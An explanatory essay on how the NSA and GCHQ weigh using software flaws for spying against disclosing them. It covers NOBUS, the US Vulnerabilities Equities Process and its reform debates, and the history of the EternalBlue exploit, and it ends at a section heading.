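# How signals intelligence agencies choose between attacking and defending

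## Two missions in one agency

Signals intelligence is the gathering of information by intercepting communications and breaking into computers. In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) does this work and also has a mission to protect American systems from the same methods. The two missions conflict when the agency learns of a flaw in a product that both its targets and Americans use. It can tell the maker, who can then fix the product for everybody, or it can stay silent and use the flaw to spy.

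Suppose an analyst finds a mistake in an operating system used by both a foreign ministry and hospitals in the analyst's own country. The mistake is a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software, hardware or a cryptographic design that lets someone do what its makers did not intend. If the maker does not yet know about it, it is also a zero-day, and the maker has not written a patch, which is corrected code sent to users.

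To use the vulnerability, the analyst needs an exploit, a working method or program that turns it into a break-in. According to Buchanan's *Nobody But Us*, a 2017 essay on American signals intelligence, an exploit typically lets the intruder run further code on the target's machine. That code can record keystrokes and the screen, resist removal and spread across the network. Installing every update on time gives the ministry little protection, because no update fixes this flaw. The hospitals are in the same position if anybody else finds it.

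An agency that discloses a flaw tells the maker about it so that it can be fixed. An agency that retains a flaw keeps it secret for possible use, which critics prefer to call "stockpiling" or "hoarding". Disclosure helps the hospitals only after the maker writes a patch and the hospitals install it, and the agency controls neither step. The ministry receives the same patch, but the exploit keeps working there until the ministry installs it. For this reason, Buchanan says that disclosure only partly deprives an agency of its access.

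Disclosing a flaw is also irreversible, whereas an agency that keeps one secret can still disclose it later. This gives the agency a constant reason to wait, and the hospitals remain at risk while it does.

### When rivals used their own machines

For most of the history of codebreaking, this choice hardly arose, because a country could fix weaknesses in its own equipment without fixing the enemy's. Buchanan illustrates this with two cipher machines of the Second World War, the German Enigma and the American SIGABA, which both used electromechanical rotors. The Allies captured an Enigma and learned to read its traffic, while American forces guarded SIGABA closely and had orders to destroy the machines before an enemy could capture them. Breaking one machine did not weaken the other. Although the designs were similar, an American who noticed a weakness common to rotor machines could have had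 SIGABA altered without the Germans hearing of it.

Much the same was true during the Cold War. Healey points out in *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2016) that the Soviet Union used its own communications technology, so breaking it put no American company or power station at risk. The internet ended that separation because governments, companies and criminals all began buying similar or identical products. An adversary's army may run Windows, as large parts of the US government do. The encryption that protects a criminal group's messages on Signal also protects the billion or so users of WhatsApp. Microsoft cannot practically patch Windows for Americans alone, so an agency that wants Windows to stay vulnerable in another country has to leave it vulnerable in its own.

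Attack and defense still conflict little over some products, because the severity of the conflict depends in particular on how many of a product's users live at home. Healey gives the example of a zero-day in the Russian-made S-400 air defense missile. The NSA or the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) could keep it secret without the consent of the Department of Homeland Security, since nobody in America depends on that system. When a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published NSA tools in 2016, security researchers complained far more about the tools that attacked American products than about those that attacked firewalls from the Chinese company TopSec.

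### The NSA, Cyber Command and GCHQ

A flyer that the NSA issued in 2019 describes "two interconnected missions". The agency uses signals intelligence to gather what adversaries wish to keep secret, and cybersecurity, which it formerly called information assurance, to protect "vital national security information and systems". The agency's current page, *Mission & Combat Support*, lists the same two missions and adds that the NSA "enables computer network operations". It also describes the NSA as a combat support agency within the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself.

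The defensive mission is narrower than the word "cybersecurity" suggests. The NSA defines it as preventing threats to national security systems, with a focus on weapons and the companies that supply the military. The hospitals in the example fall outside that definition. If the NSA considered only this formal duty, it could in principle protect military networks from a flaw with a private workaround, keep the flaw secret, and regard both missions as fulfilled. Admiral Michael Rogers told the Senate in 2014, in testimony that Healey quotes, that when the NSA withholds a flaw it looks for other ways to reduce the risk to national security systems "and other US systems". It is hard to see how far such measures can protect a hospital without revealing the flaw.

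The NSA also shares its chief with US Cyber Command, the part of the military that conducts operations in cyberspace, an arrangement that Washington calls the "dual hat". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Analysis of a Potential Cyber Military Service*, Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered the command's creation in 2009, and the NSA lent it people and equipment at the start. General Joshua Rudd now holds both posts. The Senate confirmed him by 71 votes to 29 in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump NSA, Cyber Command Pick Confirmed by Senate After Holdup* (2026). President Trump had fired the previous chief, General Timothy Haugh, almost a year earlier.

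Officials have argued over the dual hat since Cyber Command began work in 2010. The Record's *Cyber Command, NSA to remain under single leader*, a 2025 report, lists complaints that Cyber Command drains resources from the NSA, that a uniformed officer should not run the world's largest spy agency, and that the two jobs are too big for one person. Trump's advisers had considered a split, but senior officials shelved the idea after estimating that it would take up to three years to dissolve the arrangement and another three to rebuild the two bodies. The Record reported that the defense law for fiscal 2026 then further protected the dual hat. Rudd (2026) told senators in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* that holding both posts lets him make and carry out decisions "at the speed of war".

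This dispute is about speed, workload and money, and hardly concerns the handling of software flaws, though the dual hat is relevant to that too. Cyber Command defends the military's networks, so its commander has his own reasons to want Windows patched. But it also conducts attacks in support of war plans, which means that both its own attackers and the NSA's spies, who serve under the same general, can use a flaw that is kept secret.

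The NSA is also reorganizing internally. Matishak (2026), in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, reported in September that Rudd is replacing the existing directorates with centers for China, cybersecurity, artificial intelligence, combat support and global intelligence. The aim is to get intelligence to the battlefield faster, and a former official expected the centers to be fully working by January 2027. The NSA's elite hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations, will probably go to global intelligence. Its hackers and the cybersecurity staff would then answer to different chiefs, and a dispute between them over a flaw might have to go to Rudd or his deputy. About ten years ago, a reorganization named NSA21 tried instead to combine offense and defense, and many current and former officials regard it as a failure. Matishak found it unclear how the new plan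 will change relations with Cyber Command. Paul Nakasone, who led both organizations from 2018 to 2024, called the overhaul "probably necessary" but said its success would depend on how the agency carried it out, according to Otto (2026), in *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’*.

The closest parallel abroad is Britain's Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), an intelligence agency that contains its own defensive arm, the National Cyber Security Centre (Infosecurity Magazine, *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*). GCHQ (2018) publicly acknowledged that, although it has a long record of disclosing flaws, it keeps some secret when it judges that doing so better serves national security.

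### Equities and "nobody but us"

Officials use the word "equities" for the competing interests that government bodies have in the same flaw. These interests go beyond spying and safety. Healey lists the military, the intelligence agencies and the police among those who use exploits, and the departments of Commerce, Treasury, Energy and Homeland Security among those who want flaws fixed, but cautions that Homeland Security has its own law enforcement agencies and can be on both sides. A software company has a commercial interest in its customers' trust. Diplomats also have an interest, since a country that reports flaws may find other governments easier to deal with. The US procedure for weighing these interests, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), takes its name from the term. British usage differs slightly. *The Equities Process*, from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office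 (IPCO), which oversees GCHQ, explains that an "equity" is the flaw itself.

The NSA has preferred to resolve this conflict by looking for flaws that only it can use, which it calls NOBUS, for "nobody but us". If no other attacker can use the analyst's flaw, the agency can read the ministry's files without making the hospitals less safe. Buchanan describes NOBUS as a general approach to signals intelligence that also covers tapping cables and making legal demands on companies. It relies on several kinds of advantage, and an agency can check some of them much better than others.

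Computing power is the easiest to check. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, gave the example of an encryption weakness that is useless without "four acres of Cray" supercomputers, and said that the agency has no ethical or legal duty to get it patched. Buchanan offers a possible real case. Much of the internet's encryption relies on a method called Diffie-Hellman, in which the two ends of a conversation agree on a large prime number. Many products reuse the same few primes. By one estimate, a machine costing several hundred million dollars could crack one such prime a year, and cracking the first would open two-thirds of the world's virtual private networks, the encrypted links that companies use to connect their offices. The NSA, with a budget above $10 billion, could afford such a machine, but nobody outside the agency knows for certain whether it built one. A few other states could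 perhaps afford one too, and like the NSA they do not publish how much computing power they have.

Some weaknesses are also useful only to an agency that can reach the traffic, which can keep rivals from exploiting them. Geography has given the United States and its allies an advantage in access. According to a leaked NSA estimate, about 90 percent of the world's internet traffic once crossed American territory. Russian and Chinese telecommunications companies have much poorer access to the cables.

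A weakness can also be a back door, a deliberate opening in a design, that even someone who knows it exists cannot open without a secret key. The NSA's back door in the encryption component Dual_EC_DRBG was of this type. In theory the key keeps others out, but Buchanan recounts how this protection can fail. In 2012 an unknown party gained access to the code of network equipment made by the American company Juniper. The code already contained a back door that many people attribute to the NSA, and the intruder replaced the numbers that served as its lock with new ones. The intruder could then decrypt the traffic. Juniper's customers included NATO and the US government.

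The remaining advantage is skill. An agency may believe that a flaw is so obscure, or so hard to turn into an exploit, that no rival will manage it. An agency can estimate what a supercomputer costs, but it cannot inspect what people in another country have already noticed, and Buchanan names this as one of the hard judgments in the approach. For ordinary software flaws, the belief that no rival can exploit them has to rest on skill, because computing power is not the barrier. EternalBlue, the Windows exploit that the NSA reportedly used for five years, did not require supercomputers.

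### How a retained flaw stops being exclusive

An agency can lose its monopoly through rediscovery, when someone else independently finds the flaw it has retained. The agency normally doesn't know when this happens. A rival service that finds the analyst's flaw will keep quiet for the same reasons the agency did, and the hospitals may be under attack for months before anyone connects the break-ins. Researchers' estimates of how often rediscovery happens differ widely.

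Leaks are rarer than rediscoveries but can do more damage at once, because a leak can release finished exploits for many flaws, while someone who rediscovers a flaw must still write the exploit for it. The Shadow Brokers' first release, in August 2016, contained fifteen exploits, and Healey notes that several appeared to use zero-days in security products from Cisco, Juniper and Fortinet that protect American companies and infrastructure. WikiLeaks published a collection of CIA hacking tools the following year. An agency that notices a theft at least has a chance to warn the product's maker before the thief publishes.

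The remaining route is capture, in which a target sees the exploit used and copies it. To break into the ministry, the agency has to send its exploit to the ministry's computers, where a watchful defender may record it. Lawfare raised this possibility when discussing a powerful flaw that GCHQ reported to Microsoft. The public does not know whether GCHQ used the flaw and reported it only after seeing an opponent pick it up. GCHQ might equally have disclosed the flaw as soon as it found it, or caught someone else using it. A flaw that the agency never uses yields no intelligence, but each use risks exposing it. The risk is greatest against skilled targets, who are also the ones the agency needs zero-days for, since careless targets often fall to old flaws that they never patched.

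How much any of these events harms the hospitals depends on why the flaw counted as NOBUS. If others lacked the computing power to exploit it, a leak reveals a weakness that most of the world still cannot use. The agency still loses, because an adversary who merely learns what it can break will avoid it, according to internal NSA documents that Buchanan cites. If others lacked only the skill, a leaked or captured exploit removes that obstacle, and anyone with a copy can use it against the hospitals the same day.

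Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A government might try to build it and let an intelligence agency control the program's priorities, access and secrecy. Such an intelligence-run AGI program would face the analyst's choice between attacking and defending, but about far more than software flaws. Would it favor offense over uses that protect people broadly?

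## The US process for deciding on vulnerabilities

Until 2010 the NSA alone decided which flaws to disclose. Healey describes a strong internal procedure in the early 2000s, which weighed how much intelligence the NSA would gain or lose and left the final decision to the director. According to Mozilla's *VEP History* (2017), a timeline from the maker of the Firefox browser, the procedure also had to settle disputes between the agency's Signals Intelligence Directorate and its Information Assurance Directorate. Michael Hayden told Healey that the NSA never took these decisions lightly, though it might once have leaned toward offense. No other department had a formal part in the decisions, so nobody responsible for banks or power stations had a say when the NSA kept secret a flaw in software that those institutions ran.

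### The rules of 2010

This changed, at least on paper, after President George W. Bush signed a directive on cybersecurity in January 2008, following several years of intrusions into American and British government computers. The directive gave several cabinet members 120 days to plan how offensive measures could help defend US networks (Polley, 2022, *To Disclose, or Not to Disclose, That Is the Question*). Their plan recommended a common process for zero-days. A working group under the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, then drafted the process, and the government issued it in February 2010.

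The U.S. government's 2010 policy on vulnerabilities is public in a redacted copy that officials released, *Commercial and Government Information Technology and Industrial Control Product or System Vulnerabilities* (2015). Agencies had to submit any newly discovered flaw that was not publicly known to a secretariat in the NSA's Information Assurance Directorate, which had until the end of the next working day to pass the submission on. Experts from the interested agencies then tried to agree on a recommendation to an Equities Review Board of senior officials. The board decided by majority vote if it could not reach consensus. According to Healey, the NSA also chaired the board.

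Two provisions favored keeping flaws secret. No agency could tell anyone outside the government about a flaw until it had gone through the process, so an NSA defender who wanted to warn Microsoft had to wait for intelligence officials to give their views. Agencies could still act at once against an attack in progress. Flaws that agencies had found before the rules took effect were exempt, although agencies were expected to volunteer any that looked especially dangerous.

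For about three years the departments hardly used the new process. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, said the NSA kept reviewing the vulnerabilities it found without bringing them to the White House, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. A former White House official also told Healey that the VEP was "dormant". The defensive departments had gained a vote, but the NSA still made the decisions because nobody above the agencies forced them to bring the flaws they found to the board.

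### The Review Group and Heartbleed

The pressure to revive the process came from outside. In 2013 Edward Snowden, who had worked for an NSA contractor, leaked a large collection of documents on the agency's surveillance. Obama appointed a Review Group on Intelligence and Communications Technologies, which reported in December. The group, as quoted by Healey, wanted the government to generally get zero-days patched quickly. It would let the government use one only rarely and briefly, for high-priority intelligence, and after a senior review by every department concerned. It also wanted the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), the president's forum for foreign and military policy, to manage the reviews.

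Obama accepted the recommendations in January 2014, according to Healey, but the resulting policy was classified, and the public learned about it gradually. In March, Admiral Rogers told the Senate that the default was to disclose flaws in products that the United States and its allies use.

A month later a private security firm announced Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the software library that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. Anyone who exploited it could steal information that the encryption should have protected. Within days Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known about Heartbleed for at least two years and had regularly used it to gather intelligence.

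The government denied this. ODNI said that no part of the federal government had known of the flaw before April 2014, and that officials learned of it when a private-sector report made it public. The NSA also denied prior knowledge on Twitter, and the White House repeated the denial.

No public evidence has settled whether the NSA knew of the flaw. The timing counts somewhat against Bloomberg's account. The flaw entered the code in 2012, so for the NSA to have known of it for two years by April 2014, it must have found it within a few months, which is possible for a very capable agency but quick. The denial was also specific and on the record, and Healey, who treats the Bloomberg story as false, points out that the government had never before said whether it held a particular flaw. Still, outsiders could not check the denial, and the NSA had just lost a good deal of public trust. A writer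 for Just Security, a law and policy forum, noted that some people did not believe it.

To make the denial credible, ODNI revealed that the VEP existed. Daniel (2014) then published *Heartbleed*, the fullest account of the process any official had given. He argued that disclosure usually makes sense because the American economy and military depend on the same internet as everyone else. In his view, neither building a "huge stockpile" of secret flaws nor giving them up completely would serve national security.

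Daniel listed nine questions that he asked when an agency wanted to withhold a flaw. He asked how much the internet's core, other critical infrastructure, the economy and national security systems relied on the product, whether the flaw posed a significant risk if left unpatched, and how much harm a hostile state or criminal group could do with it. He also asked how badly the government needed the intelligence, whether it could get that intelligence another way, and whether it could use the flaw briefly before disclosing it. The remaining questions were how likely someone else was to find the flaw, whether the government would notice if they used it, and whether anyone could patch it or otherwise reduce the danger.

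These are sensible questions, but Daniel gave them no weights and wrote that there were "no hard and fast rules", so two officials could agree on all nine answers and still disagree about what to do. His language was also looser than the Review Group's. The group would have allowed secrecy only rarely and briefly, whereas Daniel promised disclosure "in the majority of cases", a standard the government could meet while keeping four flaws in ten secret. Goldsmith (2014), in *Thoughts on White House Statement on Cyber Vulnerabilities*, called the statement admirable but thought it implied that policy fell short. Just Security objected to the exception for "a clear national security or law enforcement need", because that need is why an agency wants to keep a flaw secret.

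The larger change was that the NSA could no longer decide alone, though it continued to run the secretariat. Daniel took over as chair of the Equities Review Board, and an agency that lost there could now appeal through the White House's committees as far as the president.

### What the lawsuit brought out

The public still could not read the policy. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act on May 6, 2014, and sued ODNI and the NSA on July 1. In September 2015 the government produced a copy with every reference to "offensive" use blacked out. EFF reported that the government's lawyers said even admitting to such use would damage national security, although Daniel had discussed using secret flaws to collect intelligence in a post on the White House website in April 2014.

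EFF's lawyers cited statements like his to the court, and in January 2016 the government released a version that acknowledged offensive uses. By then this was the only document still in dispute, according to the U.S. District Court's *Order re Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2016). In March the judge upheld the few remaining redactions, according to EFF's account of the case.

In an earlier post about the lawsuit, EFF observed that none of the documents it had obtained seemed to be newer than 2010. Outsiders could therefore study the rules that agencies had neglected, but they had to rely on blog posts, interviews and testimony to learn how the White House had changed the process since.

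In November 2017, after the Shadow Brokers had leaked NSA tools, the White House voluntarily published a new charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017). New America's Open Technology Institute welcomed the release in *OTI's Statement on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process Charter* (2017), after long criticism of the process as too secretive. The charter puts the public's interest in cybersecurity first and makes disclosure the default unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. It does not define that interest, and one of Polley's eleven recommendations is to define it.

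### One flaw, step by step

In the earlier example, an analyst found a flaw in an operating system that both a foreign ministry and American hospitals run. If that analyst works at the NSA, the flaw qualifies for review because it is new to the US government and neither the maker nor the public knows about it. Polley describes most of what happens next.

The NSA's contact person sends the secretariat a description of the flaw, a list of the affected products and a recommendation, in this case to retain the flaw. The secretariat is part of the NSA but must act neutrally, and the charter allows another agency to take over the job. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies on the Equities Review Board, which then have five business days to claim an equity in the flaw and say whether they agree with the NSA. Homeland Security objects because of the risk to the hospitals.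 Experts from both agencies meet with the secretariat and have seven business days to reach agreement. If they fail, the case goes to the board, which meets monthly.

Ten bodies have permanent seats, with one representative each: the departments of State, Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Commerce and Defense, the CIA, ODNI and the White House budget office. Polley reads the charter as placing the NSA under the Defense Department, together with Cyber Command. If so, the NSA's defensive staff cannot vote against its spies, and any disagreement between them must be settled before the Defense representative speaks.

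No health agency has a permanent seat in the process. An agency without one can join the discussion of a flaw if it shows that it has a stake in it, but Polley found nothing in the charter on how such an agency would learn that the flaw exists. Hospitals therefore depend on Homeland Security to consider their interests.

The members weigh four groups of interests: defense; intelligence, law enforcement and military operations; commerce; and relations with other countries. The charter treats defense in the most detail. For the hospital flaw, the members would ask which versions of the operating system it affects, how widely people use them, and whether an attacker who knew of the flaw would probably exploit it and succeed. They would also consider the damage an attack would cause and the possible remedies. If the members cannot agree, they vote.

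If the board votes to disclose a vulnerability, the NSA has five business days to contest the decision and give its reasons. If it does, the president's national security adviser and the NSC staff choose whether to send the dispute to a committee of deputy cabinet secretaries, to the cabinet members or to a full meeting of the NSC.

Zero Day describes the possible outcomes. If the board decides to disclose a flaw, the agency that found it has seven business days to act on the decision. The board can also choose an option between disclosing and retaining the flaw, such as telling only selected organizations, limiting how the government may use the flaw, or alerting the maker by "indirect means", which the policy does not explain. If the board retains the flaw, it must reconsider every year until the flaw is disclosed, becomes public, or is patched. If an agency learns that criminals or a foreign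 state are using the flaw, it must tell the secretariat, and the board's members then have one business day to decide whether to disclose it.

A contested flaw can take thirteen business days to reach the board and then wait up to a month for the next meeting. If an agency appeals, the software's maker might hear nothing for two months or more. Healey's 2016 study recommended that the president forbid agencies to use a flaw until the board had approved keeping it. Otherwise an agency could delay the procedure while it exploited the flaw, and would lose little if the board eventually voted against it.

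### Flaws that never reach the board

The most serious exception covers flaws that an agency buys under a nondisclosure agreement, which requires it to keep the seller's method secret. The problem became public in 2016, when the FBI paid for a tool to unlock an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers. The FBI bought only the use of the tool, and the contract barred it from learning which flaw the tool exploited. Officials then concluded that they knew too little about the flaw for a review to be useful. James Comey, the FBI's director, said this arrangement saved money, although the reported price was still six figures. Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of the NSA, thought the FBI should have submitted the flaw for review.

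According to Zero Day, flaws bought on condition of secrecy remain exempt from review. This is hard to reconcile with the NSA's own reasoning. A seller who wants secrecy usually intends to sell the same flaw to other customers, so others can often buy the exempt flaws too. These flaws are therefore less likely to be NOBUS ("nobody but us", meaning that only the NSA can exploit them) than almost any the NSA finds itself, and they need review more.

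Flaws that a foreign government shares under a memorandum of understanding are also exempt. An agency must still report exempt flaws to the board's chair and tell the other members how many it has excluded, but the members cannot vote on those flaws.

Healey believes that the process never covered flaws in products that Americans and their allies do not use. A senior NSA official told him in 2016 that the agency also left out of its published figures flaws with no real effect on security and flaws in software that the maker no longer updates, such as Windows NT. Leaving out obsolete software is reasonable if nobody still runs it, but hospitals and factories often keep old systems for many years.

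### How many flaws does the government keep?

The NSA has published one figure for how often it discloses flaws. In the fall of 2015 it stated that it had historically disclosed 91 percent of those that went through its internal review and were in products made or used in the United States. Makers had fixed some of the other 9 percent before the NSA could notify them, and it had kept the rest for reasons of national security. Rogers had told an audience at Stanford in 2014 that the agency shared the greatest number of the flaws it found "by orders of magnitude", but the ratio of 91 to 9 is about one order of magnitude.

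The 91 percent disclosure rate is of little use without the total number of flaws reviewed. If the NSA reviewed 100 flaws, it kept at most nine, but if it reviewed 5,000, it may have kept up to 450. The rate also gives a minor flaw in an obscure program the same weight as one that gives access to every Windows machine, so an agency could disclose 91 percent of its flaws and still keep those that would do the most damage if others used them.

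Healey and his students at Columbia University estimated how many flaws the government kept each year before 2014. They started from a leaked budget of $25.1 million for buying flaws in fiscal 2013. That would buy about 250 flaws at $100,000 each, and the NSA would keep about 25 of them if it disclosed 91 percent. They assumed that the NSA found as many flaws itself as it bought, and that other agencies bought a similar number, which gives about 75 retained flaws a year. With a more realistic spread of prices, up to $1 million for the best flaws, the same method gives about 15. Allowing for a threefold error, they concluded that the government had been keeping dozens a year.

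The weak step in the estimate is applying the 91 percent disclosure rate to purchased flaws. The NSA gave that figure for flaws "discovered" in products that had gone through its review, and an agency has little reason to spend $1 million on a flaw and then disclose it. If the NSA bought flaws at the lower price and disclosed none of them, it alone would keep 250 a year. Healey acknowledged that the evidence for this period was limited and had only moderate confidence in the estimate.

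Healey was more confident about the years from 2014 to 2016, when he thought the government kept fewer than ten flaws a year. His best evidence was a press report that in one year, probably 2015, the White House had reviewed about 100 flaws and kept about two for offensive use. A former NSC official who had worked on the process later repeated the figure in print. Healey also reasoned that researchers had caught only 40 to 54 zero-days in use worldwide in 2015, fewer than he would expect if several governments each held dozens. This argument is much weaker, because the count leaves out zero-days that went unnoticed. For example, the firewall exploits that the Shadow Brokers leaked dated from 2013, and as far as Healey knew, nobody had publicly discovered the flaws in the three years before the leak.

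Healey estimated from these yearly numbers that the United States had dozens of zero-days in total, probably no more than 50 or 60. He assumed that half of all unused flaws become worthless within about a year. Zero Day cites a 2017 RAND study of one collection of flaws, which found that they generally lasted seven years or more. If the government's flaws last nearly that long, its stock is larger than Healey estimated, even if it adds very few each year.

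The first official count of disclosed vulnerabilities covers fiscal 2023 and appears in ODNI's single-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. ODNI sent it to Senator Ron Wyden near the end of the Biden administration, and he later published it. Agencies disclosed 39 vulnerabilities to makers or the public, of which 29 were new submissions and 10 were flaws from earlier years that the board had reconsidered. The law requires ODNI to report how many of the 39 have patches, but ODNI does not know because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information.

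The page omits how many flaws the government retained, how many it reviewed and how many were never reviewed. The 39 disclosures would imply about four retained flaws if the NSA's old disclosure rate of 91 percent still applied, or 39 if the rate had fallen to half, and no public information rules out either number.

The ten reconsidered flaws are evidence that the annual review sometimes changes the outcome, as reformers hoped when they asked for it. But Healey believed the government kept fewer than ten in a year. Perhaps the board was clearing a backlog, or agencies had begun to keep more. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, inferred in Zero Day that each time an earlier review considered one of these flaws, the members must have decided that the risk had not risen enough to stop using it. ODNI has not explained what changed in 2023. If someone else had started exploiting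 the flaws, the annual review deserves less credit.

Congress meant these figures to appear every year, with a public appendix going back to 2018. The 2023 appendix was the only one available when Zero Day wrote about it, and no later one appears to have come out. The intelligence committees receive a classified version, but an aide to Senator Ron Wyden said the public still cannot tell how often the agencies that use flaws outvote those that want them fixed.

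### Arguments for keeping flaws

Officials who defend keeping flaws secret point to the intelligence they can provide. Daniel wrote that by disclosing a flaw, the government may lose intelligence that could stop a terrorist attack or the theft of American technology, or that could expose even more dangerous flaws that foreign hackers are using. Rob Joyce, who held Daniel's post under President Trump and issued the 2017 charter, argued that some flaws are needed against "extremely capable actors" who would otherwise go undetected (quoted in the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight*, 2017). The benefits are secret, so outsiders cannot compare them with the risk to the hospitals. The argument is still strong for a few flaws and a few targets, but it does not justify keeping a flaw when an agency could get the same intelligence by other means, as Daniel recognized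 in his own questions.

Dave Aitel and Matt Tait, two security specialists with intelligence backgrounds, wrote in 2016 that they saw no clear evidence that Russia and China use the same zero-days that the United States holds. If the collections do not overlap, disclosing a flaw deprives the NSA of a tool without weakening its rivals. Inglis replied, in an interview with Healey, that "we are not the smartest guys on the planet". Healey added that fewer flaws are better even if the overlap is small.

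Aitel and Tait were right to ask for evidence, but its absence only weakly supports their position, because every state hides its zero-days. Their argument also considers only the risk that someone else will rediscover a vulnerability, not that it will be leaked or captured.

The political scientist Joseph Nye started from the opposite assumption in 2015. He wrote that if the United States always disclosed zero-days after a limited period, it would destroy their value as weapons for other countries and criminals too, without a treaty or any need for verification. This works only if rivals depend on the same flaws. Nye therefore disagrees with Aitel and Tait mainly about the rate of rediscovery, which researchers can try to measure.

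According to Polley's summary, Aitel and Tait also complained that the board puts inexpert officials in charge of operational decisions and makes intelligence officers wait when time is short. Moussouris gives this some support. She said that even Microsoft struggles to judge the risk from a flaw, because it cannot trace all the medical devices and banking machines that contain its code, and that a government board knows less than Microsoft. But the NSA has the same difficulty, and knows more about a ministry whose messages it wants to read than about the hospitals that use the same software. Inglis, who had helped to run the NSA, regarded the board as one of the government's "checks and balances" and did not think its purpose was to make the agency more efficient.

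Some intelligence officers worried that disclosing a flaw might show adversaries what the United States can do, because an adversary who learns of the flaw could search old records for signs that somebody had used it. The board's power to alert a maker indirectly may reduce this risk, though it would not hide the patch. Mike Tanji, a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst, objected that intelligence agencies should not put internet security above their actual missions. That fairly describes a spy's job, but as Healey answered, three administrations had made internet security a national priority, and the White House should weigh that against spying.

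### Arguments for reform

Few of the reformers wanted to ban agencies from keeping vulnerabilities secret. In 2016, Ari Schwartz and Rob Knake, two former NSC officials, accepted the process but proposed making it stricter. According to Healey and Polley, Schwartz and Knake wanted the president to put the process into an executive order, the board to review retained flaws periodically, and Homeland Security to replace the NSA as secretariat. They also called for public annual reports and an end to nondisclosure agreements that let agencies avoid review. Others, including the security technologist Bruce Schneier, criticized the lack of transparency.

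The government has since adopted the periodic review and published the charter. It has released one of the several public reports it is required to produce. Vulnerabilities covered by nondisclosure agreements are still exempt from the process, and the NSA still serves as its secretariat.

The secretariat may be the least important of these. It passes on submissions and keeps records, and moving it to Homeland Security would mainly reassure people who distrust the NSA. Polley's interviews with specialists and others involved in the process supported leaving it where it is. The interviews raised more doubts about the board. They suggested that an official's home agency influences his or her decisions, and that representatives with ties to the intelligence community may be tilting the results because they are in the majority. Counting the State Department or the Treasury as a defensive vote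 can be misleading, since each has its own intelligence office.

Nobody on the board represents software companies or their customers. Healey noted that company representatives would learn secrets about their competitors' products, and suggested appointing retired industry experts with security clearances instead. Polley also found that the process gives more attention to the government's interests than to those of consumers and industry. Agencies could object that more openness might expose their sources and methods. This is a valid concern for individual flaws, but Healey thought the board could publish basic statistics at little risk. An adversary would learn almost nothing about where to look from a yearly total of retained flaws.

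The proposal to give the process a firmer legal basis has become more important since 2016. Apart from the duty to report to Congress, the VEP is policy rather than law, so a president can rewrite it as long as the administration notifies the intelligence committees. After Trump returned to office promising more offensive hacking, Healey told Zero Day that he could easily imagine the default becoming "to keep unless there is a reason to disclose". Healey and Daniel (2026) have since argued in *After the Flood* that the process must also change because AI is about to uncover a mass of new flaws.

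## EternalBlue, from NSA tool to WannaCry and NotPetya

EternalBlue is an NSA exploit for a flaw in the Windows file-sharing service. The agency developed it in the early 2010s and used it for more than five years, according to ITPro's *US security agency 'linked to Baltimore hack'*, which cites the Washington Post for the length of use. The VEP was dormant for the first of those years, so the NSA could decide alone whether to tell Microsoft.

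Most of what the public knows about that decision comes from former NSA employees who spoke anonymously to the Washington Post in May 2017. They said the exploit brought in an extraordinary amount of intelligence, and one compared using it to fishing with dynamite. But the exploit also worried them, and some officials discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that the agency should tell Microsoft about it. One former employee said that if a target had noticed the exploit and turned it against the United States, the whole Defense Department would have been vulnerable.

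These people spoke just after their old tool had caused a worldwide emergency, which gave them some reason to remember having had doubts. But the danger they described was real and easy to foresee. The US military ran Windows, so even the NSA's narrow defensive mission covered the flaw.

There is no public evidence that anyone outside the NSA reviewed the flaw before the theft. The exploits in the Shadow Brokers' first release dated from 2013, and Healey concluded that they would not have gone through the review process the White House took over in 2014. EternalBlue was probably at least as old. The rules at the time also did not require a second review of a flaw an agency had already decided to keep.

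### From the theft to the patch

The Shadow Brokers appeared on August 13, 2016, offering to auction the hacking tools of the "Equation Group", a Russian security company's nickname for the NSA. Earlier leakers such as Snowden had given journalists documents about policies and programs, but this group was selling working code. The Century Foundation, an American think tank, pointed out that the companies whose products the tools attacked learned of the theft only when the Shadow Brokers announced it.

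That first release mostly concerned firewalls. On January 8, 2017, the group advertised a collection of Windows exploits and listed its contents. The files it published in April included the listed exploits, with the same version numbers, according to emptywheel's *The Shadow Brokers Vulnerability Equities Process*, a post on a national security blog. The NSA could therefore have recognized its own Windows tools from the public advertisement in January.

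Microsoft issued the patch, MS17-010, on March 14. The NSA had told the company about the flaw at some point after learning of the theft, according to security experts in a Reuters story published by Fortune as *The Wannacry Cyber Attack Puts NSA Hacking Back Into Focus* (2017). Nobody has published the date of the warning. In April, Microsoft said that only reporters had contacted it "in relation to the materials released by Shadow Brokers", as quoted by emptywheel (2017). Both accounts can be true if the NSA described the flaw without mentioning the theft, or if the spokesperson meant only that day's release.

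The group published the Windows tools on Good Friday, April 14. Researchers at first feared that the exploits worked on up-to-date machines (Roberts, 2017, *Hackers Warn of ‘Microsoft Apocalypse’ After Latest NSA Leaks*). Late that night Microsoft said it had already patched most of the flaws. Its list matched EternalBlue to the March patch (reproduced in AskWoody, *Shadow Brokers and what the leaks mean to Windows users*). Versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer maintained were still exposed (Fortune, 2017).

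EternalBlue had therefore stopped being a zero-day a month before the public could download it. It still worked on every machine without the patch, and attackers no longer needed the NSA's skill to use it.

### Why nobody had to click

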